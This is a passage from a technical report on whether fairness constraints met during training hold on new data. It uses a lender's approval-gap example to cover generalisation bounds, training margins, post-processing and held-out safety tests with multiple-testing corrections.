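The sampling error slightly more than doubles from the top row to the bottom row, while the bound grows fivefold. Actual overfitting doesn't necessarily grow as fast as its upper bound, but the smaller group appears to be the main problem in both columns.

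Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so it splits the data by label as well as by group. The bound then depends on the smallest of these subsets, which in the earlier example of the lender's 1,000 applicants is the 80 creditworthy members of B. For the same value of I, the bound is 0.545√I, nearly four times the bound for demographic parity.

In the experiments, related bounds tracked the measured overfitting closely. But estimating the information term took many training runs, and the result applies to the average over runs, so a lender cannot use it to certify the one classifier it has trained.

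The same dependence on small groups appears in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, who allow several groups and more than two possible predictions. Their guarantee covers the mixture of models from a training run, and their bound on its excess contains one term for each group a:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(eN_a/d)+\log(m^2/\delta)}{N_a}},$$

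where N_a is the number of records from the group, m is the number of possible predictions, and d is a version of the VC dimension for models that output scores. Take d = 10, m = 2 and δ = 0.05, with groups of 8,000, 1,900 and 100 records. The terms are 0.10, 0.19 and 0.61, before multiplication by constants. The group with 1 per cent of the records accounts for two-thirds of the total, and collecting more records from the largest group would not reduce its share of the error at all.

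### When the constraint is an equality

A lender might demand a gap of exactly zero. Even if the gap is zero on the training data, it is almost never zero in the population, because of sampling error. The developer can only hope for a population gap close to zero and a loss close to the lowest possible.

Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, bound the error in that loss. Let P* be the lowest population loss of any model that meets the constraints, and D̂* the best value of the dual problem on the training sample. Then

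$$|P^*-\hat D^*|\le(1+\lVert\gamma_\phi\rVert_1)L\nu+L\,L_\theta R(\nu)+(1+\Gamma)\,\zeta.$$

The first term is the approximation error of a finite network, similar to the one in the bound for inequalities. L and L_θ measure how sharply the losses and the model's outputs can change, and ‖γ_φ‖₁ is the total size of the multipliers in an idealised problem with unlimited flexibility. In the last term, ζ bounds the sampling error across all candidate models, and Γ is the larger of the multiplier totals on the population and on the sample. With ζ = 0.02 and Γ = 2, the last term is 0.06, and more data reduces it.

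The new middle term, R(ν), is the greatest distance in parameter space between a model that nearly meets the constraints and the closest model that meets them exactly. A developer can tighten an inequality constraint slightly so that a model with a small approximation error still meets the original limit. An equality can't be tightened this way, and a small change in its target may require very different parameters.

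Barthakur and Chamon also need a stronger version of strict feasibility. For every target close to the required one, in every direction, there must be models that meet it on both the population and the sample. For the lender, this means that some classifiers must slightly favour A and others must slightly favour B. The guarantee weakens as constraints are added. With three constraints and δ = 0.05 for each estimate, it holds with a probability of at least 80 per cent. It covers only the value of the loss, so it does not limit how far the trained model's gap is from zero.

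In a COMPAS experiment with ten random splits of the data, requiring exact parity gave the smallest difference between the highest and lowest group rates. A tolerance of 0.0001 did about as well, and 0.01 did noticeably worse. So exact parity is a workable training target, although one cannot confirm from a finite sample that a model has reached it.

### Bounds that a developer can compute

The lender still has no numerical bound for its own classifier, but PAC-Bayesian theory can provide one from the training data alone. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution over classifiers, called the prior. Training replaces it with another distribution, the posterior, which favours classifiers that did well. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It takes the place of log M above, so the bound depends on how much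 training changed the distribution rather than on how many classifiers were available.

In a simple version of the bound, for a classifier that picks at random from the posterior for each applicant, the population gap is at most the training gap plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(4\sqrt{n_A}/\delta)}{2n_A}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(4\sqrt{n_B}/\delta)}{2n_B}}.$$

With 8,000 records from A, 2,000 from B, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 5, the addition is 0.087, two-thirds of it due to B. A training gap of 0.05 would guarantee only that the population gap is below 0.137. Even if training had not moved the distribution, the addition alone would be 0.069, which is more than the lender's limit.

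Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, prove a tighter version. They compute upper and lower limits for each group's rate separately and take the largest difference those limits allow. Their training method minimises a weighted sum of the bounds on the error rate and the gap, so each classifier comes with its own guarantee.

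A guarantee for a randomly picked classifier has the same weakness as the mixtures described earlier, since the average gap can be small even when individual classifiers have large gaps. Bastian and colleagues therefore extend the bound to a deterministic classifier, a weighted vote among rules that each compare one feature with a threshold.

The table gives their bounds for this classifier after training for demographic parity, averaged over five runs. The fourth column is the error rate from always predicting the more common label.

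| Data and groups | Records | Smaller group | Error of a constant answer | Bound on error | Bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), gender | 48,842 | 33% | 24% | 21.5% | 5.3% |
| Adult, race | 48,842 | 14% | 24% | 21.5% | 4.1% |
| COMPAS, gender | 5,278 | 20% | 47% | 40.3% | 24.2% |
| COMPAS, race | 5,278 | 40% | 47% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| German (credit), gender | 1,000 | 31% | 30% | 37.0% | 9.9% |
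| German, age | 1,000 | 15% | 30% | 37.0% | 19.2% |
| MEPS (medical visits), gender | 15,839 | 48% | 18% | 21.9% | 39.8% |
| MEPS, race | 15,839 | 36% | 18% | 21.5% | 38.9% |

The bounds for the Adult dataset are tight enough to be useful. The bound for race would meet a limit of 5 per cent, and the bound for gender would narrowly miss it. The gaps on test data were 1.5 per cent for race and 3.75 per cent for gender. In the dataset, 30 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women have high incomes, so a guarantee that the gap is at most about 5 per cent is informative.

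The COMPAS bounds are much less useful. The share of people who did not reoffend differs by about 14 percentage points between the sexes and 13 between the racial groups, so even a perfect predictor would have gaps of that size. The bounds of 24 and 27 per cent are far above them. On the German and MEPS data, the guaranteed error rate is worse than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer, so the guarantee does not establish that the trained classifier is worth using. Bastian and colleagues attribute the poor MEPS results to their final optimisation step, which is difficult on data with many features.

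A small bound on the gap isn't enough either, because the bound on the error can still be large. The randomised classifier for the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, has a gap bound of 4.6 per cent but an error bound of 43.9 per cent. Predicting a low income for everybody would be wrong only 24 per cent of the time and would have no gap.

Bastian and colleagues call their bounds tight on all the data except MEPS with the deterministic classifier. They mean that the bounds are close to the measured values, but a close bound can still be too large to guarantee that a limit of 0.05 is met. At present these guarantees suit simple classifiers with tens of thousands of training records. With 10,000 records, 2,000 of them from B, the lender would probably find a test on held-out data more useful.

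## How can training make a constraint more likely to hold on new data?

If the lender trains until its classifier's measured approval gap is exactly 0.05, the population gap has only about an even chance of being within the limit. The lender can improve those odds by training to a stricter limit, enforcing the limit on separate records, or adjusting the finished classifier's decisions. All of these can make the classifier less accurate.

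### A fixed margin

A margin is an amount m by which the lender tightens the limit during training. If V̂(θ) is the gap on the training records, the trained classifier must satisfy

$$\hat V(\theta)+m\le c.$$

A fixed margin m is the same for every classifier. It must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no classifier's population gap exceeds its training gap by more than m. The population limit then holds with at least that probability, whichever classifier training selects.

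Suppose the lender has 8,000 training records from A and 2,000 from B, and chooses among M classifiers that it listed before seeing the data. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that any gap favours A. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the difference between the two approval rates, gives

$$m=\sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1{n_A}+\frac1{n_B}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta}}.$$

For 20 classifiers and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043, so the lender must train to a limit of 0.007. For 150 classifiers, the margin is 0.05, so only a classifier with no gap on the training records would qualify.

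In the earlier example of a lender with perfect information about its applicants, a limit of 0.05 forced an error rate of at least 3 per cent. A limit of 0.007 raises that minimum to 3.9 per cent.

### A margin based on the standard error

A fixed margin has to cover the least favourable candidate. The lender can instead let the margin depend on the classifier:

$$\hat V(\theta)+z\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\theta)}{\sqrt n}\le c.$$

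The fraction is the estimated standard error of the measured gap, and z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. The formula does not depend on the number of candidates because, under the conditions behind the one-half result, training on a large sample settles near a single best model, so only that model's sampling error matters.

When approval rates are near one half, the lender's standard error is 0.0125. The table shows what different levels of assurance require.

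| Chance of meeting the limit | z | Margin | Limit used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 75% | 0.674 | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| 95% | 1.645 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| 99.5% | 2.576 | 0.032 | 0.018 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about half the fixed margin for 20 candidates, and the minimum error rate with perfect information is 3.4 per cent instead of 3.9 per cent. A classifier that approves a tenth of each group has a standard error of 0.0075, so its margin is 0.012 and it is allowed a training gap of up to 0.038.

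This margin is awkward to use in training. Xue and colleagues point out that adding a standard error can make a convex constraint non-convex, and that the developer has to estimate the variance. Training software also usually updates a model from small batches of records, which works well when the objective is an average over records, but a standard error is not such an average.

### Calibrated constraints

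Xue and colleagues obtain nearly the same margin by another route. They require the limit to hold on the training sample and also on every slightly reweighted version of it. Each of the n records normally has a weight of 1/n. Let record i have weight pᵢ instead, with the weights still adding up to 1. The method considers every set of weights for which

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (np_i-1)^2\le\frac{\rho}{n}.$$

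The left-hand side is the average squared relative change in weight, a measure known as the chi-squared divergence. The number ρ sets the radius of the ball of permitted reweightings. The calibrated constraint is

$$\max_{p}\ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,g(\theta;Z_i)\le c.$$

The worst reweighting puts more weight on records that push the constrained quantity up and less on records that pull it down. Suppose the lender's sample has approval rates of one half, and the groups' total weights stay at 80 and 20 per cent. With ρ = 2.71, the worst reweighting counts approved applicants in A 0.8 per cent more and refused ones 0.8 per cent less. In B, approved applicants count 3.3 per cent less and refused ones 3.3 per cent more. A's approval rate rises by 0.41 percentage points and B's falls by 1.64, so the gap grows by about 0.021. That equals the 95 per cent margin in the table. (Xue and colleagues also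 let the groups' total weights change, which makes the margin somewhat larger.)

The match is not a coincidence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as long as no weight would have to be negative, the maximum is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(\theta;Z_i)+\sqrt{\rho}\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\theta)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Setting √ρ = z therefore reproduces the variance-dependent margin. For a 5 per cent failure probability, ρ = 1.645² ≈ 2.71 regardless of the data, and the developer doesn't need to estimate the variance separately. If g is convex in the parameters, the constraint remains convex, because any weighted average of g is convex and so is the maximum over all the permitted weights.

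Training doesn't have to search through the reweightings. For a given model, the maximum also equals

$$\min_{a>0,\;b}\ \left\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[g_i+\frac{(g_i-b)^2}{4a}\right]+\frac{a\rho}{n}\right\},$$

where gᵢ is short for g(θ; Zᵢ). The best b is the average of the gᵢ, so the squared term measures their variance. The expression is an average over records plus a simple term in a, which suits ordinary training software. The algorithm, called dual ascent, is the primal-dual training described earlier with this expression in place of the constrained quantity. In each round, it first chooses θ, a and b to minimise the training loss plus the multiplier μ times the expression in braces. It then updates μ according to how far that expression is above or below c. Xue and colleagues use a smooth surrogate for approval decisions when choosing θ, and the actual decisions when updating μ.

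Each constraint has its own radius, and a lender that wants a 95 per cent chance of meeting several constraints at once needs a higher chance of meeting each one. If the constraints are correlated, the lender must estimate the correlation to set the radii exactly. Xue and colleagues suggest training once without margins to see which constraints bind, then adding margins only to those.

Their main experiment used the Adult income data. The model was logistic regression, a weighted sum of features, and the constraint capped the demographic parity gap between men and women at values from 0.01 to 0.05. They treated the full dataset as the population and drew random training samples half its size, so they could compute each model's population gap exactly. Over 100 repetitions, uncorrected training met the limit about half the time. The corrected versions, set to meet it 60, 75, 90 or 95 per cent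 of the time, did so at about those rates. The 95 per cent setting raised the error rate by about 2 per cent compared with no correction.

With 100 repetitions, a measured success rate near 95 per cent has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. That is too large to distinguish 95 per cent from 93, but the improvement over one half is clear. When Xue and colleagues constrained false positive rates instead, the success rates varied more across limits, which they attribute to the uneven sizes of the groups and labels.

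The theory applies well to logistic regression on thousands of records but may not apply well to a large network. In the previous section's example, the network met the limit by memorising 140 applicants from B. It could meet the stricter limit of 0.029 by memorising about 41 more, while its population gap would stay near 0.12.

### Separate data for the multipliers

Cotter and colleagues address memorisation by splitting the data between the players in their version of the two-player game described earlier. The player that fits the model uses only the training data, and the player that sets the constraint weights uses only a separate validation set. If the network memorises applicants in the training data, the gap on the validation data stays near 0.12, and the weight on the constraint keeps rising.

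The split also changes what theory can guarantee. Cotter and colleagues' argument runs as follows. The validation data can influence the model only through the weights, and with K constraints there are only K + 1 weights, including the one on the loss. The possible weights can be rounded to a finite grid. For each point on the grid, the training data alone determine which model the first player returns. The grid therefore produces a finite list of models that does not depend on the validation data, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the whole list at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, each constraint's population value is within

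$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{K\log(10B/\varepsilon)+\log(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its value on the N validation records. R is the range of the constrained score, B is the largest size of any loss or surrogate, and ε is an optimisation tolerance. The number of parameters in the model doesn't appear, because a bigger network changes the models on the list but not how many there are.

The bound is still loose. The lender's limit on the absolute gap counts as two constraints, and its score ranges from −5 to 1.25, so R = 6.25. With B = 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 5,000 validation records, the bound is 0.30, six times the limit. It also covers only the difference between validation and population values. A separate guarantee that training can bring the validation gap down to 0.05 requires some model to meet the constraints by a large enough margin. The bound on the loss still depends on the size of the model.

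The proofs require either strongly convex losses or a procedure that finds a nearly optimal model for any weights, and training a neural network generally meets neither condition. For their experiments, Cotter and colleagues used a simpler version, Algorithm 3, which updates the model and the weights together and has no guarantee. They compared giving the two players separate datasets with a baseline in which both used all the same records. The table gives the error rate and then the largest constraint violation, both measured on test data and averaged over 100 random splits. A negative violation means every constraint was satisfied by some margin.

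| Data | No constraints | Same data for both players | Separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.142, 0.300 | 0.173, 0.022 | 0.199, −0.008 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 0.156, 0.278 | 0.222, 0.073 | 0.221, 0.072 |
| Adult | 0.156, 0.075 | 0.156, 0.011 | 0.169, 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 0.353, 0.046 | 0.353, 0.038 | 0.378, 0.004 |

The problem is clearest on COMPAS. Cotter and colleagues deliberately chose a network that was too complex for the data, and even without constraints its violation on the training data was only 0.004. Enforcing the constraint on the same data therefore changed little, and the test violation stayed at 0.038. Enforcing it on separate data reduced the test violation to 0.004 but raised the error rate by 2.5 percentage points. On Adult, using separate data roughly halved the violation and raised the error rate by 1.3 points. Some of the extra error probably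 comes from fitting the model to only half the records, rather than from stricter enforcement.

Business Entity Resolution is a Google dataset for deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business. Its constraints include a recall of at least 95 per cent in each of 16 countries. Enforcing the constraints on separate data brought the violation on those records closer to the violation on the test data, but made almost no difference to the test results. Training had not met the constraints even on the records used to enforce them. The average violation was 0.040 on the separate validation data and 0.026 on the baseline's shared data.

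These averages also don't show how often a run met its constraints. When Xue and colleagues tried the two-dataset method on Adult with logistic regression, it met the demographic parity limit only marginally more often than uncorrected training. This is unsurprising, because the second player stops raising the weight once the validation gap reaches 0.05, and sampling error is as likely to make that gap smaller than the population gap as larger. Separate data mainly removes the effect of memorisation, which is slight in a small model.

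The lender could combine the two ideas by tightening the limit on the validation data by a margin. With 4,000 validation records from A and 1,000 from B, the standard error is 0.018, so a 95 per cent margin would be 0.029. The lender would then aim for a validation gap of 0.021. The margin is larger than before because only half the records are used to measure the gap.

### Correcting the finished classifier

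The lender can also leave the trained classifier alone and adjust its decisions, which is called post-processing. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), the corrected decision depends only on the original output and the applicant's group, with some randomness if necessary. Classifier Y from the earlier example approves 50 per cent of A and 35 per cent of B. Approving a random 20 of the 130 applicants it refuses in B would reduce the gap to 0.05. About 17 or 18 of them would not be creditworthy, and the overall error rate would rise from 13.4 to about 14.9 per cent. The lender would also need to know each applicant's group when making the decision, which the law may restrict.

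A correction has so few adjustable numbers that it can hardly overfit. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, used this fact in a two-stage method for equalised odds. The first stage trains a classifier under an approximate constraint on half the data. The second uses the other half to choose four numbers: the probability of approval for each combination of group and original decision. They proved that, with high probability, the remaining violation is at most a constant times

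$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{nP}},$$

where P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and label. For the lender, P is the 8 per cent of applicants who are creditworthy members of B, so 10,000 records give 0.06 before multiplication by the constant. The size of the original model does not matter. They also constructed a case in which the violation after the first stage alone grows with the number of candidate classifiers.

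The first stage is still needed for accuracy. Suppose group membership matches the correct label 95 per cent of the time, another feature matches it 90 per cent of the time, and the two kinds of mismatch are independent. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses only group membership. No correction can recover the other feature from that classifier's decisions. The only way to equalise the error rates is then to ignore the decisions, which gives an error rate of 50 per cent. A classifier that used the other feature instead would satisfy equalised odds with an error rate of 10 per cent. Woodworth and colleagues show that if the first stage leaves a violation of at most α, removing it completely adds at most α to the error rate.

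This method depends on the structure of equalised odds, where four numbers are enough to fix any violation. Cotter and colleagues adapted it to constraints in general by replacing the four numbers with the weights on the constraints.

*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) extends post-processing to numerical predictions, such as credit scores. The method requires each group to have the same share of predictions below each chosen threshold. This constraint involves no labels, so the lender could set the correction using applications whose outcomes it doesn't yet know. The bound on the violation doesn't depend on the quality of the original model. Up to a constant, it is 1/√N + K²/N, where N is the number of unlabelled records and K is the number of possible scores. With 10,000 applications and 20 possible scores, the two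 terms are 0.01 and 0.04.

Such guarantees require separate data for the correction, and reusing the training data can make the violation worse. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) chose group-specific thresholds for random forests, which combine many decision trees and can fit their training data almost perfectly. Choosing the thresholds on the same training data raised the test gap from 0.235 to 0.363 on student grades and from 0.089 to 0.253 on medical visits. With thresholds chosen on a quarter of the training data held out from fitting, the gap fell to 0.007 and 0.037, though the student data have only 395 records, so the 0.007 may be partly luck. For logistic regression and gradient boosting (another tree-based method), held-out thresholds improved the gap less than thresholds from the training data did, so separate data seem to help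 most when the original model overfits badly.

### Why the lender still needs a test

Records used to set a multiplier or a threshold cannot also be used as an independent check. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), the corrected classifiers are designed to meet the chosen limit on the records used to fit the correction, or to exceed it as little as possible when it cannot be met. A gap of 0.05 on those records is therefore no evidence that the correction works on other records.

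Cotter and colleagues' results show the same effect. After each run, they reused the validation data to choose the best random mixture of 100 saved models. On the Adult dataset, the average constraint violation was zero on the validation data and 0.005 on the test data. They acknowledge that using separate data reduces overfitting to the constraints but does not eliminate it.

A margin doesn't remove the need for a test either, because its 95 per cent success rate relies on assumptions about the model and the sample size that the lender can't fully verify. The lender still needs separate held-out data, which leaves fewer records for training and so requires a larger margin. If it reserves a fifth of its 10,000 records for the test, the 95 per cent margin in training rises from 0.021 to 0.023.

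## How is constraint satisfaction tested on held-out data?

The lender tests the trained classifier on records that it kept out of training. From these records it computes an upper confidence bound on the approval gap, a number that exceeds the population gap with probability at least 1 − δ, and it uses the classifier only if this bound is at most 0.05. This safety test is stricter than checking whether the gap measured on the records is at most 0.05. A classifier whose population gap is slightly above 0.05 would pass that weaker check almost half the time.

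### Choosing a candidate, then testing it

In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built the safety test into the training algorithm, so that the algorithm as a whole meets the Seldonian criterion described earlier. It has four steps:

1. Split the records into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Use D₁ alone to choose one candidate model, θ_c.
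3. Use D₂ alone to compute an upper confidence bound U on the candidate's constrained quantity.
4. If U ≤ c, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The proof that this fails with probability at most δ is short. Hold D₁ fixed, so that the candidate is fixed too and D₂ is independent of it. If the candidate's population value V(θ_c) is within the limit, returning it is no failure. If V(θ_c) is over the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate only when U ≤ c < V(θ_c). The bound has then come out below the value it is supposed to exceed, which happens with probability at most δ. So

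$$\Pr\big(V(\theta_c)>c\ \text{ and }\ U\le c \,\big|\, D_1\big)\le\delta.$$

This is true for every possible D₁, so it is also true on average over D₁.

Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* explains that step 2 can choose the candidate in any way that never uses the safety data. The guarantee still holds if the network has memorised its training records or if training stopped far from the best model, though either makes "No Solution Found" more likely.

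The proof requires the records in D₂ to be independent draws from the population, but hospital data often violate this assumption. One comparison of racial groups in *Same Model, Different People* (2026) uses 43 readmissions from 38 patients in one group and 31 readmissions from 24 patients in another. Two readmissions of the same patient usually carry less information than readmissions of different patients, so a bound that assumes independence is too optimistic.

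The guarantee also covers only the tested model. If the lender retrains on all its records after a pass, it has a new, untested classifier. Even a change in numerical precision can alter the verdict. *Same Model, Different People* compares fairness verdicts on the same models under different numerical settings. Of 17 verdicts whose confidence interval contained the limit of 0.05, six changed with the settings, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded 0.05 did. A stricter test, which required statistical evidence that the gap was below 0.05, was more sensitive to the settings. In one case the interval ran from 0.032 to 0.046, yet compressing the model raised the p-value from 0.001 to 0.089, which turned a pass into a fail. A lender that plans to compress its classifier should therefore test the compressed version.

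The division of records between training and testing is a matter of judgement. Suppose the lender has 10,000 records, 2,000 of them from B, and approval rates near one half. If it keeps a fifth of the records for the test, the 95 per cent margin is 0.046, and the classifier passes only if the measured gap is 0.004 or less. In their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues use 20 per cent of the data to choose the candidate and 80 per cent to test it. With that split, the lender's margin would be 0.023 and a measured gap of up to 0.027 would pass, but the lender would have only 2,000 records for training.

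Step 2 can also take the later test into account. Thomas and colleagues pick the candidate with the lowest loss among those they predict will pass. In the Student's t version, they double the predicted margin, because searching with D₁ tends to find candidates whose measured gap is misleadingly small.

### Two ways to compute the bound

Let ḡ be the average of the constrained score over the n test records. Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

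$$U=\bar g+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where b is the difference between the largest and smallest values that the score can take. It holds for every sample size and every distribution within that range. It is also pessimistic, because it allows for scores that vary as much as the range permits.

Student's t uses the variation in the sample instead:

$$U=\bar g+t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

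Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and the multiplier t is about 1.645 for large n and δ = 0.05. This bound is exact if the scores are normally distributed. Otherwise it is an approximation that usually improves as n grows. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on this bound quasi-Seldonian, and point out that medical researchers accept the same approximation.

On the artificial hiring problem described at the start of the report, with a disparity limit of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time. The Student's t version needed around 10,000, and its failure rate still stayed below 5 per cent.

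The Student's t approximation can fail badly for rare events. Suppose a delivery robot has an accident on 5 per cent of its deliveries, and its developer observes ten deliveries. There is a 60 per cent chance that none of them has an accident. The measured accident rate and its standard deviation would then be zero, so the upper bound would also be zero and the robot would pass any limit.

The 2019 algorithms also leave some data unused when the groups differ in size, because they measure a difference between groups by pairing each record from one group with one from the other. With 8,000 test records from A and 2,000 from B, the lender would get a standard error of 0.016 from 2,000 pairs, compared with 0.0125 from all the records.

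### How many records the lender needs

Suppose the lender tests its classifier on 1,000 people from each group, and it approves 40 per cent of A and 36 per cent of B. The measured gap is 0.04, which is within the limit. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{1000}+\frac{0.36\times0.64}{1000}}\approx0.0217,$$

so the 95 per cent upper bound is 0.04 + 1.645 × 0.0217, or about 0.076. The lender can't certify a limit of 0.05. This doesn't mean that the classifier breaks the limit, since a population gap of 0.02 would also fit the data.

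The classifier would pass with the same measured rates only if the margin shrank from 0.036 to 0.01. That would require about 12,700 people per group under the normal approximation (Student's t for large samples), and about 30,000 under Hoeffding's inequality applied to all the records without pairing. These sample sizes depend heavily on how close the measured gap is to the limit. In the table, A's approval rate is 40 per cent and B's is lower by the measured gap.

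| Measured gap | People per group, normal approximation | People per group, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 1,200 |
| 0.02 | 1,430 | 3,330 |
| 0.03 | 3,200 | 7,490 |
| 0.04 | 12,700 | 30,000 |
| 0.045 | 50,800 | 120,000 |

These sample sizes are just large enough for a given measured gap to pass. If the population gap is 0.04, half of all samples will have a larger measured gap, so testing 12,700 people per group gives only an even chance of passing. An 80 per cent chance requires about 29,000 per group.

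A random sample must be larger when one group is small. If the lender can choose whom to sample by group, it needs 12,700 applicants from each. If it samples at random and B makes up 5 per cent of applicants, it needs about 130,000 applicants, of whom about 6,600 are members of B. Getting 12,700 members of B would take about 254,000 applicants, but fewer are enough because the sample includes so many members of A that it leaves almost no uncertainty about A's approval rate. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) accordingly measures the size of an audit by the smallest number of records needed from each group, which grows as 1/ε² for an error of ε.

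*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) instead uses a model to predict a classifier's gap from its answers to a limited number of queries. The researchers trained classifiers to have a wide range of gaps, then used 1,155 of them to train the predicting model. An auditor could use the prediction to decide where to look first. But its accuracy depends on the new classifier resembling the earlier ones, an assumption the safety test does not need.

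For rare events, the developer can calculate the probability exactly instead of approximating it. Suppose a robot must have accidents on fewer than 1 per cent of deliveries. If its true accident rate were 1 per cent or more, the chance of n accident-free deliveries in a row would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. So 299 accident-free deliveries in a row are enough to certify a rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and 2,995 are enough for a rate below 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the limit gives about the number needed. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 accident-free deliveries for the 1 per cent limit, because it doesn't account for the low variance of rare events.

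A plan that requires 299 deliveries without an accident is hard to pass. Even a robot with an accident rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. To allow one accident, the developer must plan for 473 deliveries from the start.

### Finding no violation

Many fairness audits assume that the constraint is satisfied and report a violation only if the data contradict that assumption. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) assume that a group's approval rate equals everyone else's. They test this with the normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones.

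With the lender's 1,000 people per group, the gap of 0.04 is 1.84 standard errors from zero (p = 0.065). An audit at the usual 5 per cent level would therefore find no significant violation, although the upper bound on the same data is 0.076. With fewer records, a model is more likely to pass this kind of audit but less likely to pass a safety test. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier refuses 90 per cent of people overall, a disadvantage to a group with fewer than 35 members can't be statistically significant, even if the classifier refuses all of them.

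Their test is useful for avoiding accusations of discrimination that are based on noise. But it is not good evidence of feasibility, because a classifier can pass while exceeding the lender's limit or fail while meeting it. With 100,000 people per group, for example, a gap of 0.01 would count as a violation even though it is far below the limit.

### Testing more than once

The proof of the safety test covers only one candidate, and the risk of passing a classifier that violates the constraint grows with the number tested. If the lender tests 20 classifiers with δ = 0.05, all with population gaps just above the 0.05 limit and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

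The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. Each of the 20 classifiers must then pass at a level of 0.0025, which raises the margin from 1.645 to 2.81 standard errors. With 1,000 people per group, the margin is 0.061, so even a classifier with a measured gap of zero would fail.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer less costly corrections. Their method takes a trained model with some adjustable settings, such as approval thresholds, and tests each setting against the hypothesis that it breaks the limit. The evidence against that hypothesis is a p-value, and a small one means that a setting over the limit would rarely have produced such a good result. For an average of n scores between 0 and 1 with measured value R̂, *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives the version based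 on Hoeffding's inequality:

$$p=e^{-2n\,\max(0,\;c-\hat R)^2}.$$

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 10 per cent and the measured rate is 7 per cent on 1,000 held-out records. Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of 0.165, so the setting fails the test at the 5 per cent level. *Learn then Test* uses a sharper inequality that accounts for the lower variance of low error rates. It gives a p-value below 0.005 on the same data, so the setting passes.

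If the lender can guess in advance which classifiers are safest, it can avoid dividing δ by using fixed-sequence testing. It ranks the 20 classifiers using only D₁, then tests them on D₂ in that order, each at the full 5 per cent level, and stops at the first failure. To accept any infeasible classifier, it must first accept the first infeasible one on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent. The lender may then use the most accurate accepted classifier, even if it also measures accuracy on D₂, because the chance that any accepted classifier is infeasible is at most 5 per cent. However, if the first classifier on the list fails, the lender accepts none of them.

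These corrections need not be overly conservative. In one of the experiments, an image classifier had to flag at most 5 per cent of ordinary images as unfamiliar, and to leave the correct label out of its list of possible answers for at most 1 per cent of those it did not flag. With δ = 0.1, a related sequential procedure broke the limits in 10 per cent of random splits, which is the maximum allowed.

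Retesting after a failure also needs a correction. Suppose the lender sees a measured gap of 0.07, adjusts the classifier and tests it again on the same records. The second classifier depends on D₂, so the proof no longer applies. One solution is to hide the measured gap and reveal only that the test failed. The next classifier is then the same whatever the size of the gap, so the lender can plan K attempts in advance and test each at δ/K. Fresh records make each new test valid by itself, but the risk of ending with an infeasible classifier still accumulates, and five attempts at 5 per cent each can raise it to 23 per cent.

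A single fixed candidate that must pass several constraints needs no correction for multiple testing. Suppose the lender limits the gap at each of eight branches and tests each limit with δ = 0.05. An infeasible classifier breaks the limit at one or more branches, and it is accepted only if it passes the test at every such branch. The probability of that is at most 5 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues express this rule by taking the largest of the p-values. The earlier two-branch example had a combined risk of 10 per cent because it covered any procedure that meets each limit with 95 per cent probability, not just one that tests a single candidate against both limits.

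The same reasoning applies to an absolute gap, which is two constraints, one in each direction. Thomas and colleagues give each direction δ/2. This is safe but stricter than necessary for the decision, since a gap can't exceed 0.05 in both directions at once. The lender does need a correction if it wants to claim that all eight of its published upper bounds are correct. More constraints still make passing harder. If a good classifier has an 80 per cent chance of passing at each branch and the branches are independent, it passes all eight only 17 per cent of the time.

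### A limit that holds on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a weaker guarantee that requires much less data. It applies when raising a setting λ makes the model more cautious and never increases the loss in any individual case.

Suppose the lender wants to refuse at most 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants. Lowering the approval threshold can never turn an approval into a refusal, so this requirement fits. The lender takes n creditworthy applicants from its held-out records and scores each refusal as 1. It then picks the highest approval threshold for which

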